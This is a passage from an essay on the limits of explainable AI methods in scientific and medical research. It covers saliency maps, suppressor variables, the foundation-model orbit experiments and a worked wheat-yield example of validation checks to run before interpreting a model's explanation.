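| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. But their table also shows a small effect without a warning. People given no explanation rated the faulty model 4 out of 5, the same as the sound one, while those given saliency maps or concept scores rated it 3 even without a warning. These explanations therefore made people a little more doubtful about the faulty model, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using it.

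### The dispute in medicine

In medicine, critics have argued that validation should replace explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept that explanations can help developers understand a model's general behaviour, but doubt that a doctor can use one to decide whether a particular prediction is right. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, so the doctor has to guess. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather test models thoroughly, inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the data, and advise against requiring explanations.

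Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that explanations and trials can be used together. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, and think that thorough evaluation should be the default. But trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it helps if explanations let developers first discard models that depend on something medically absurd. They add that the point about heat maps applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a health record, an explanation might identify body mass index and blood glucose, and a doctor can judge whether these are sensible grounds for a prediction.

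They also argue that misuse does not make a tool worthless. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, yet few people conclude that science should give up significance tests. They propose training as the remedy, which is a reasonable hope, but in the experiment with 200 people, a warning about shortcuts did not lower the median rating that users of saliency maps gave the faulty model.

A randomised study offers more direct evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge the likely causes. Some cases came with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps that showed which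 parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had a useful effect, but even at the top of that interval the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no model.

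This supports the critics' view of heat maps at the bedside, but it does not test what Cinà and colleagues recommend for health records. The blood-pressure drug example supports their recommendation. It also fits the critics' position, because a developer and a clinician found the fault by looking at SHAP totals for thousands of patients rather than one patient's explanation. On the evidence so far, explanations are more useful for checking a model during development than for deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

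The case for explaining a model is stronger when there is no good way to test it. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue that physicists need to understand how a model works in order to check and trust a claimed discovery, and that a transparent analysis is easier to debug. They ask for much less understanding when a network only speeds up an existing simulation. Physicists can then find where the network fails by comparing its answers with those of the original simulation. Similarly, a doctor can check a prediction of diabetes by waiting to see whether the patient develops it. But a scientist who wants to learn how an unfamiliar process works has no such check on her conclusions, so an odd explanation may be one of the few warnings she gets that the model is faulty.

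### Plausible and implausible explanations

An implausible explanation can be stronger evidence about whether a model is sound than a plausible one. Suppose experts would find the explanation plausible for 90% of sound models and 60% of faulty ones. If a model is equally likely to be sound or faulty, a plausible explanation raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 60%, while an implausible one lowers it to 20%.

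These percentages are invented, but the experiments suggest that faulty models often have plausible explanations. A network trained on wrong labels produced nearly the same maps as one trained on the right labels, and untrained language models had readable features. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation would produce about equally plausible maps for a trained and a random network, so the map would hardly be evidence.

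An implausible explanation is less informative if sound models often have one too. If 30% of sound models did, finding one would lower the probability that the model in the example is sound only from 50% to 43%. In science, an implausible explanation may also be a discovery. Researchers who reject every model that conflicts with their beliefs will learn nothing new about the phenomenon.

An implausible explanation should therefore lead to a further check, as it did in the successful cases. Grout and colleagues went back to the records of the patients who took blood-pressure drugs, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers, and the critics of the cancer study recounted the microbes. The results did not depend on what anyone found plausible.

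People seldom make this kind of check when an explanation looks plausible. Grout and colleagues corrected and retrained their models until the clinician was satisfied with the leading inputs. This is a sensible way to remove faults, but the final list of inputs would have looked medically plausible whether or not any faults remained.

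## Whether an accurate model and a faithful explanation are enough

Suppose a scientist has avoided all the faults described so far. Her data are clean, her model predicts new cases about as well as any model could, and her explanation describes the model correctly. Oh and Jin argue that she still cannot publish the explanation as an account of how the phenomenon works, and that neither better predictions nor a more exact explanation would change this.

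### What the two tests compare

A reliability test compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. But the scientist wants to make a claim about the structure of the phenomenon, which neither comparison involves. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean the phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

This matters because different processes can produce the same outputs, so a model can predict well without working as the phenomenon does. Two models that always make the same predictions have identical test results, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, even if only one of them works as the phenomenon does. A scientist who knows only that her model is reliable and its explanation faithful cannot tell which of the two she has. Stricter tests would not help, because both models would still pass.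 Oh and Jin conclude that evidence about structure has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

They distinguish a how-actually claim, about how a phenomenon works, from a how-possibly claim, about how it might work. A reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to establish a how-actually claim. They can support a how-possibly claim, but only if the explanation also fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an input in the explanation is part of the phenomenon's structure or only helped with prediction in the training data.

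In their appendix, Oh and Jin discuss three cases, each with a model that matches the phenomenon more widely than the one before. The easiest case to detect is the COVID-19 models that relied on side markers in X-rays and did badly at other hospitals.

Next, Oh and Jin suppose that a shortcut works everywhere anyone can test it. Their example is the position in which staff place a patient for an X-ray. If sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another, a model that uses posture and a model that uses the state of the lungs make the same predictions for every available patient. Testing at a new hospital distinguishes the models only if the pattern breaks there, as it did with the side markers. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would also distinguish them, but the example assumes that no such patient is available. Researchers would have to edit an image to create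 one, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Both require knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice that researchers can't get from the model or its explanation.

In the last case, the model uses no shortcut and agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, but it may still produce its outputs by different steps. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan gives the example of two programs that compute factorials. Given 7, one keeps a running product, while the other multiplies 7 by the factorial of 6, which it finds the same way. Both return 5,040. Oh and Jin add that a scientist whose model happens to have the right structure is only lucky, since she would have had the same grounds for her belief if the structure had been wrong.

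This last case supports a narrower conclusion than the other two. SHAP values, partial dependence curves and counterfactuals depend only on a model's outputs, so they would be the same for both programs and cannot reveal the steps inside. They can still correctly describe the effect of changing an input. If the model's outputs match what would happen when somebody sets the inputs to any chosen values, its predictions of such effects are correct however it works inside, and Oh and Jin count counterfactual relations as part of the structure. If the outputs match only the average outcome among cases that already have those values, the predicted effects may all be wrong.

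Oh and Jin accept that if a scientist builds known causes into a model, a faithful explanation of the model can describe the phenomenon. But she did not learn those causes from the model, because she put them there herself. The constraint also doesn't ensure that the model gets finer details right. For example, if the model can let a gene affect a disease only through a certain protein, the explanation may reflect that route correctly and still be wrong about how the gene changes the protein.

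### A predictor with no effect

A simple example shows how far apart prediction and effect can be. Let $C$ be the severity of an infection, which nobody measures. Let $Y$ be the patient's fever and $P$ the level of a protein in the blood, with

$$Y = C + e_1, \qquad P = C + e_2.$$

All quantities are normally distributed with mean 0. The severity has variance 1, and the two noise terms are independent with variance 0.05 each. The protein is then a proxy for the infection. Its squared correlation with the fever is $1/1.05^2$, so it explains about 91% of the fever's variance.

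The best possible predictor is $P/1.05$, or about $0.95P$. Suppose a model has learned this exactly, so its excess error is zero. The SHAP value for a patient with a protein level of 2 is 1.9, the partial dependence line has a slope of 0.95, and a counterfactual lowers the protein by 1.05 to lower the predicted fever by 1. The methods agree and describe the model correctly. But a drug that removed the protein from the blood would not change the fever, because $P$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn more generally in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that different explanation methods can agree and all be wrong.

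Suppose instead that the protein does cause the fever, with $Y = P/1.05 + e_3$, where $e_3$ has a variance of about 0.098. The protein and the fever then have the same joint distribution as before. A scientist would collect the same kind of data, train the same model, get the same test score and see the same explanation. But lowering the protein by 1 would now lower the fever by 0.95. No number of further observations of $P$ and $Y$ could distinguish the two situations.

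A small experiment could show whether the protein affects fever. If 50 patients take a drug that lowers the protein by 1 unit and another 50 go without it, the difference between the groups' average fevers has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to tell an effect of 0.95 from no effect. Measuring the infection would also help. If the infection, $C$, were among the inputs in the first situation, the best possible predictor would be $C$ alone, and the protein would disappear from the explanation.

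### Inputs that only cancel noise

The protein is at least associated with the fever. An accurate model may also depend on an input that has no association with the outcome at all. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give two minimal examples. In the simpler one,

$$X_1 = Y - X_2,$$

where $X_2$ is independent of the outcome $Y$. The model $X_1 + X_2$ recovers $Y$ exactly, because adding $X_2$ cancels the disturbance in $X_1$.

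If $Y$ and $X_2$ each have variance 1, $X_1$ alone explains half the variance of $Y$, and the two inputs together explain all of it. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling $X_1$ raises it to 4. The partial dependence line for each input has a slope of 1. Somebody who knew only $X_2$ could not predict $Y$ any better than by guessing the average, but a reader of these explanations would naturally conclude that $Y$ tends to be higher when $X_2$ is higher.

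Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then adjusts blood pressure for age, so age appears important even though it has no association with the disease.

Their other example is a classification problem with two equally common classes, coded as 1 and −1. The input $X_1$ is the class plus noise, and $X_2$ is pure noise that is correlated with the noise in $X_1$. With the variances from their illustration (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear rule predicts class 1 when $X_1 - 1.01X_2$ is positive. It classifies 97% of cases correctly, compared with 87% for $X_1$ alone, and gives slightly more weight to $X_2$, which is unrelated to the class, than to $X_1$. Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs therefore doesn't solve the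 problem, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also points out.

Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence, gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that can assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that these methods are unreliable for scientific discovery, because a feature can have a non-zero score without being associated with the outcome.

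This is a fair warning, but the scores do reflect a true conditional association. In the simpler example, among cases with the same $X_1$, $Y$ rises by exactly 1 for every unit of $X_2$. The mistake is to read this as an association between $X_2$ and $Y$ across all cases. Conditional partial dependence, which uses only realistic combinations of inputs, produces a flat line here, correctly showing no such overall association. So a scientist can get the right answer about the overall association from the same model if she chooses a suitable method.

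Neither kind of association measures the effect of an intervention. In the simpler example, raising $X_2$ would not change $Y$. It would not change the model's prediction either, because $X_1$ would fall by the same amount. The ordinary partial dependence line rises only because it holds $X_1$ fixed.

### Orbits without gravity

These examples have at most two inputs. A large network with plenty of data might have to discover the mechanism to predict many different cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary orbits, where scientists already know the mechanism.

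Researchers simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of true forces and examined its predictions for the rest. They first gave it the forces at 1% of the points for our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

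They then repeated the test on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. For comparison, they used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the forces by copying from the most similar cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples of that method's predictions.

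Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same network, so they are better evidence that no simple law fits its predictions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the simple method received the masses, while the network had to infer them, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose positions in principle reveal the masses, but the forces it predicted again followed a wrong law.

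Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network can predict moves well by learning only as much about the board as the predictions require. They trained networks on lists of moves, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board.

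A later study got a network to represent forces, but only with help. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

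When the network was given two past positions, a linear formula could calculate the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a linear formula could now calculate the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

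The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so a scientist who chose between the two by test error would have picked the one that represents forces less well. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that two are enough to determine the next under Newton's laws. They also had to know to look for force. Oh and Jin say that this kind of outside knowledge is necessary. Being able to read the force from the network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it to predict.

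### Understanding from an opaque model

Sullivan is more optimistic. She argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they do not understand. She sees the main obstacle as link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Someone can learn from this model without knowing whether it was run on a computer or a table, or in what order the coins moved.

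At first they learn only that mild individual preferences could produce segregation. To claim that such preferences segregate real cities, they need evidence about why people move house. Researchers found limited evidence of this about twenty years later, and Sullivan holds that the model explained nothing about real cities until then.

Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that evidence from outside the model has to support a how-actually claim. They differ mainly in emphasis. Sullivan defends opaque models against the charge that nobody can learn from them, while Oh and Jin criticise scientists who expect the model and its explanation to be enough. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan writes that even if machine-learning models do not resemble the phenomenon, they can be useful in the way that highly idealised toy models are. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*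 (2026) also doubts that an ordinary deep network represents its target, but proposes that one can if its design follows a scientific theory.

Rowbottom and colleagues (2024) offer a more direct challenge in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI*. According to the no miracles argument, the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that if this argument is sound, so is the same argument for successful AI models, which would then accurately represent critical aspects of what they model.

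The orbit experiments limit how much this could establish. A model's success may be good evidence that it has found some real regularity, but it doesn't show which one. A network that represents ellipses represents something true about orbits, which is enough to explain its success even if it doesn't represent gravity. Similarly, the protein predicts fever because both depend on the infection.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, object to Sullivan because they doubt that even a great deal of evidence linking a model to its target is enough for understanding. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, has excellent evidence behind it, but its predictions do not explain how a protein folds. Boge and Mosig think explanation methods can help if scientists turn the results into testable hypotheses.

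### Explanations that led to a test

Oh had earlier defended explanation methods on similar grounds. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that these methods can contribute to scientific knowledge even if they only approximate a model, as long as scientists state the limits of the approximation and test what it suggests. Its main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the study's best-performing neural network relied on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also drew attention to fat cells.

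Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from the fat cells to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. This result does not depend on the network, since anyone could measure the same distances, but it is still an association. Klein and colleagues suggest that fat cells affect nearby islets through chemical signals, but they would need an experiment to establish that.

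Oh's two papers are compatible because the earlier one credits a whole process that includes the test, while the later one examines how much the model and the explanation can establish without that test. The *AI4X Roadmap* likewise calls for interpretation to be part of a cycle of hypothesis and validation.

Boge and Mosig's best example comes from drug research, where Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from those that act on one. SHAP values showed that, for one pair of targets, the models relied on a caffeine structure within the molecule. This suggested that the structure makes a compound act on both targets. The researchers searched the literature and found an earlier study of different caffeine-based molecules that also acted on both.

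Boge and Mosig consider this strong confirmation, and it does reduce the chance that the pattern was a quirk of the original compounds. But a search for more caffeine-based molecules that act on both targets is not a severe test, because it could miss those that act on only one. Feldmann and colleagues' own data included a few of these, and the models misclassified nearly all of them, so the caffeine structure alone is not enough to make a molecule act on both targets. Boge and Mosig propose stronger tests, such as altering the structure or comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without it.

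Jürgen Bajorath, who worked with Feldmann on an earlier study, is also cautious. In the University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025), he describes current models as "purely statistical and correlative in nature". To find out whether a highlighted structure causes the effect, he says, researchers typically have to make and test the molecule and others that contain the same structure.

Agreement with existing knowledge is weaker support. Boge and Mosig discuss a network that identifies a genetic subtype of cancer from tissue images. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which doctors already link to that subtype. This is reassuring about the network, but almost all of the explanation comes from the existing theory. The maps would have tested a new idea about the disease only if they had highlighted something the theory did not already include.

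### Association, intervention and mechanism

How much a scientist can learn from a reliable model and a faithful explanation depends on the kind of claim she wants to make. Claims of association have the best support. Someone who knows the protein level can predict the fever with a typical error of about 0.3, compared with 1.0 without it, whatever causes the fever. Oh and Jin do not dispute this, because what they call structure excludes merely predictive regularities. Freiesleben and colleagues designed their property descriptors for claims of association. The explanation method has to match the association, as the suppressor examples show, and the claim applies only to the population the data represent. If many patients started taking a drug that removes the protein, the association would weaken.

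The model and explanation can also justify testing the hypothesis that the protein causes the fever, even though it might be false.

To predict the effect of an intervention, a scientist needs evidence about causes, which she can get from the way she collects her data. Suppose experimenters set each patient's protein level at random, so that it no longer depends on the infection, and train a model on the results. If the protein has no effect on the fever, the best possible predictor is now a constant and its partial dependence line is flat. If the protein causes the fever, the line has a slope of 0.95, the true effect. The same explanation method now supports a causal claim because the data came from an experiment. Without an experiment, the scientist would have to assume that no unmeasured cause affects both the protein and the fever, and she cannot check that assumption with a test score.

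People can know that a treatment works without knowing how, as the history of scurvy shows. Boge and Mosig recount that the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and that the British navy began to issue them daily in 1797. But for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. Some crews had drunk boiled juice or juice from copper containers, and others had been given West Indian limes instead of lemons. Scientists could explain these failures only after they identified vitamin C in the 1930s. People could have learned that lemons worked from a reliable model trained on crews with fresh lemons and a faithful explanation that ranked lemons first, but they would not have learned to avoid boiling the juice.

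## What to check before explaining a scientific model

Once a scientist knows what kind of claim she wants to make, she can check most of what the claim requires before she interprets an explanation. Each of the checks below misses some faults. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, so an early failure can spare her the later ones.

A hypothetical wheat study with invented figures shows how these checks fit together. An agronomist has records of 1,500 fields on 150 farms in one region, ten per farm, all from a single harvest. For each field she knows the yield of a sample plot, in tonnes per hectare, and 12 inputs, including soil moisture in April, April rainfall, fertiliser, sowing date and wheat variety. She plans to train boosted trees and explain them.

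### The claim and the test split

She first writes down her claim, before seeing any explanation. She should name the population and the quantity, state whether the claim concerns an association or an intervention, and specify what result would count against it. Her draft reads: "On wheat farms in this region and the one next to it, April soil moisture is the strongest predictor of yield, and yield rises with it." By "strongest" she means the highest permutation importance on held-out farms, and she will name a single input only if it ranks first in at least 90% of refitted models. Writing the claim down does not test the model, but it helps her catch a mismatch between question and data. If she had wanted to know what irrigation would do, she would have noticed now that she could not learn this from records of ordinary farming without further assumptions.

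The test split has to match the claim. Her claim is about farms she has not visited, so she trains on 120 whole farms and tests on the other 30. The mean squared error is 0.9. A random split of the fields would have given 0.7, which understates the error on new farms. Holding out farms does not catch a leak that was in the data before the split. She also has only one harvest, so she cannot test whether the pattern holds in other years.

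### Baselines, the noise ceiling and the learning curve

She then compares the trees with simpler predictors on the same 30 farms.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield of the training fields | 2.0 | 0% |
| Map coordinates only | 1.7 | 15% |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 40% |
| Boosted trees | 0.9 | 55% |
| Noise ceiling | 0.5 | 75% |

A trivial baseline shows whether a score is high only because the outcome is easy to predict. For example, a model predicted civil war with 97.5% accuracy, but so did a rule that repeated the previous year's outcome. The linear regression shows whether the flexible model is worth its complexity. If the two had tied, explaining the regression would have been better, because she can read its coefficients directly. But a leak can improve every model in the table, and a missing input can worsen all of them, so comparing the models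 may not reveal either problem.

The noise ceiling is the highest R² that any model could reach with these inputs. To estimate it, she uses 200 fields where farmers harvested two sample plots. Both plots have the same recorded inputs, so no model can predict the difference between them. The squared difference averages 1.0 and includes the noise of both plots, so the noise variance is 0.5, which puts the ceiling at 75%. The true ceiling may be lower, because two plots in one field also share things that nobody recorded, such as a plant disease. Even so, apart from sampling error, the model's excess error over the best possible predictor is at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

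A learning curve shows how the error falls as the training set grows. With 15, 30, 60 and 120 farms, the errors are 1.30, 1.10, 0.97 and 0.90. Each doubling reduces the error by about 60% as much as the previous one. If that continues, the error will level off near 0.8, so adding more farms of the same kind would reduce it by only about 0.1. A learning curve can show that a sample is too small, but a flat curve doesn't mean the model is good. The linear regression's error would level off too, at a higher value, because the regression can only fit straight-line relationships, however much data it has.

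### Shuffled outcomes

Next she shuffles the yields, retrains and tests the model, and repeats this many times to see how well it scores when there is nothing to learn. If $b$ of $N$ shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N}.$$

If 3 of 999 shuffled runs score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004. The formula adds one to each count because the real data are one more arrangement. If the inputs had nothing to do with the outcome, the real arrangement would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of landing in the top four would be 4 in 1,000.

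That argument holds only if the shuffled data resemble the real data in every other respect. Fields on the same farm have similar yields, so she moves each farm's ten yields to another farm as a block. If she shuffled single fields, the shuffled scores would vary too little and the p-value would usually be too small. In her study, none of the 999 shuffled runs does as well as the real one, so the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with that many runs.

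A low p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that yield is unrelated to all 12 inputs taken together, so it shows only that some signal exists. It does not show which input matters, how much it matters, or whether the model has captured the relation well. In a large sample, almost any signal will produce a low p-value. With 5,000 cases, a correlation of 0.07 is about five standard errors from zero, although it accounts for only 0.5% of the variance.

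A data leak would also look like signal, so she shuffles the raw yields and repeats all the data preparation each time. A leak in the preparation would then raise the shuffled scores too.

The shuffled models are also worth explaining. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) warns that an input with many categories can have a high average SHAP value even if it carries no information. One input in its data had 173 different genes for only 199 cases. In the wheat records, variety has 90 categories. The average size of the SHAP values for soil moisture is 0.35 tonnes in the real model and 0.05 in the shuffled ones. For variety it is 0.15 and 0.14, so the agronomist removes variety from her findings.

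### Calibration and outside data

A model is well calibrated if its predictions are right on average at every level. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. For a quantity such as yield, a regression of the observed values on the predictions should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Calibration matters for explanations because they measure effects on the scale of the model's predictions. Doubling every predicted log-odds leaves the order of the patients and therefore the AUC unchanged, but it doubles every SHAP value on that scale. A calibration check detects this exaggeration. A model can pass the check and still have no predictive power, since predicting the average for everybody is perfectly calibrated.

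On the 30 held-out farms, the slope is 0.98. The agronomist then tests the model on 25 farms in the neighbouring region, where the error is 1.1, the slope is 0.9, and the predictions are on average 0.3 tonnes too high. That average shift accounts for 0.09 of the 1.1 and doesn't change the shape of any partial dependence curve. With a slope of 0.9, real differences between fields are about 10% smaller than predicted ones. She had decided in advance to restrict the claim to the first region if the slope fell below 0.7, so the claim still covers both regions.

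Testing a model on outside data exposes shortcuts that work only where the training data came from. But if richer farmers in both regions own the wetter land and buy better seed, a model that uses wetness as a proxy for seed quality will still pass the test.

### Combinations that no field has

Soil moisture and rainfall have a correlation of 0.8 in the wheat data, so a partial dependence plot would include artificial fields with a dry April and waterlogged soil. The agronomist measures how far each artificial field is from the nearest training field and flags those that are farther away than 95% of the real held-out fields. When she varies soil moisture over its full range, from 10% to 40%, she flags 35% of the artificial fields. After she restricts the range to 18–30% and switches to accumulated local effects, the share drops to 6%, close to the 5% for real held-out fields.

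This check catches explanations that depend on predictions far from the data. The result depends on how she scales the inputs when measuring distance, and the check cannot detect a model that is wrong about ordinary fields.

### The refits, where the study fails

So far the agronomist has one model and one ranking. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, recommend splitting the data at random many times and recording the finding and the test error each time. Comparing the findings shows how much the result depends on noise, and the test errors show whether the model fits badly. Both checks are necessary because a badly fitting model can produce the same wrong finding every time.

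Resampling doesn't test the effect of the analyst's choices, such as which fields to exclude for hail damage. According to *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), changing such choices in biomedical studies may alter the results about as much as resampling the data does. The agronomist therefore refits the model 50 times, varying the farms, the random seed and the rule for excluding hail-damaged fields.

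Soil moisture ranks first in 29 of the 50 refits and rainfall in the other 21. A random forest with nearly the same test error also ranks rainfall first. The researcher had required soil moisture to rank first in 90% of the refits, but it did so in only 58%, so the study fails this step and she has to give up the claim about soil moisture.

Discarding both inputs would be a mistake, though. Allen and colleagues describe the same problem with the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few inputs. The lasso may pick just one of several correlated inputs in each sample, so none looks stable even if all of them matter. The agronomist instead shuffles moisture and rainfall together. She also groups the other inputs by subject, so that the pair doesn't rank higher merely because it combines two inputs. The pair now ranks first in all 50 refits and in the forest.

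We can claim only that fields with a wetter April, measured by soil moisture and rainfall together, have higher yields, and that these two inputs predict yield better than any other group of inputs.

### Simulated harvests

To test whether her pipeline can recover a known answer, she keeps the real inputs and replaces the yields with artificial ones generated by a rule she chooses. She adds enough noise to bring the R² close to the real one. Under the first rule, soil moisture raises yield by 0.6 tonnes per standard deviation and rainfall has no effect. Over 200 simulated harvests, the pipeline ranks moisture first in 64% and the pair of moisture and rainfall first in 97%. So even if only moisture mattered, she would often have picked rainfall, and the split result on the real data is little evidence that both matter. The average estimate of the effect is 0.52 tonnes instead of 0.6, so her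 method somewhat understates effects. Under a second rule, in which neither input matters, the pair ranks first in 1% of the harvests.

The *AI4X Roadmap* calls for synthetic data sets with known explanations for the same reason. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a method for finding gene interactions. The method passed such a test, keeping its false-positive rate under control on simulated data with no interactions. But scientists can simulate only what they think of. The artificial farms, for example, have no unrecorded causes unless the agronomist includes them.

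### New data or an experiment

Before the next harvest, the agronomist combines moisture and rainfall into one measure of spring wetness and writes down a prediction that yield will rise by 0.6 tonnes for each standard deviation increase in wetness. An ordinary regression on 400 fields from 40 new farms across both regions gives a rise of 0.5 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Testing a written prediction on a new harvest catches patterns peculiar to one year and findings that came from trying many analyses on the same records.

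The researcher's final claim is that in two harvests in two regions, fields with a wetter April yielded about half a tonne more for each standard deviation of wetness. This does not show that water caused the higher yields, because wetter fields may also have deeper soil, which nobody measured, and she has not irrigated randomly chosen plots.

If a study produces a long list of findings, researchers must choose which ones to test. In *Position*, a critique of practice in genomics, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) advise sampling at random from the whole range of importance scores, registering the choice in advance and reporting the failures. Testing only the highest-scoring findings could not show whether they hold up more often than low-scoring ones.

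Some studies limit their claims to match their evidence. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Classifying Preoperative Anxiety* used data from a single hospital, with only 79 cases of the outcome. The study kept each patient's records on the same side of every data split and computed SHAP values only for patients the model had not seen. It removed a display of scoring weights because nobody had validated it, and presented the results as a basis for future research, not for bedside decisions.

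### What published standards require

The agronomist's procedure combines requirements from several standards, and no single standard includes them all. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, ask for both predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy, which is how faithfully an explanation represents the model. They write that anything extracted from a model that approximates the data poorly is "unlikely to be accurate". They warn against relying on average error alone, since a model may be much worse for one class of cases. They also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. However, they set no minimum accuracy. An interpretation of a weaker model may still be useful, but checking it against outside evidence, such as another experiment, is then especially important.

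Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, extend this to a whole project. They use predictability as a reality check on the model. Computability concerns what data collection and algorithm design are feasible. Stability requires results to hold under reasonable changes to the data, the model and the analyst's judgment calls, from how the problem is worded to how the results are interpreted. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends repeating such checks as often as resources allow and documenting each one.

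Allen and colleagues, who focus on discovery, want findings to generalise to new data, as predictions should, and they explain why this is harder to test for findings. Anyone can calculate a prediction's error, but there is no agreed measure of how accurate an interpretation is. Many methods also return a result even when there is nothing to find. For example, an algorithm set to find five clusters will return five even if the data contain no real clusters.

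Two checklists cover reporting. REFORMS (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) has 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning, including which population the claim is about, how the researchers ruled out leakage and whether the findings would hold elsewhere. TRIPOD+AI is for medical prediction models. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues explain in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) that it specifies what a paper must report for readers to judge the model, while its companion, PROBAST+AI, helps them judge whether the work is sound. A paper could therefore comply with TRIPOD+AI even if nobody had tested the model elsewhere, as long as it reported this.

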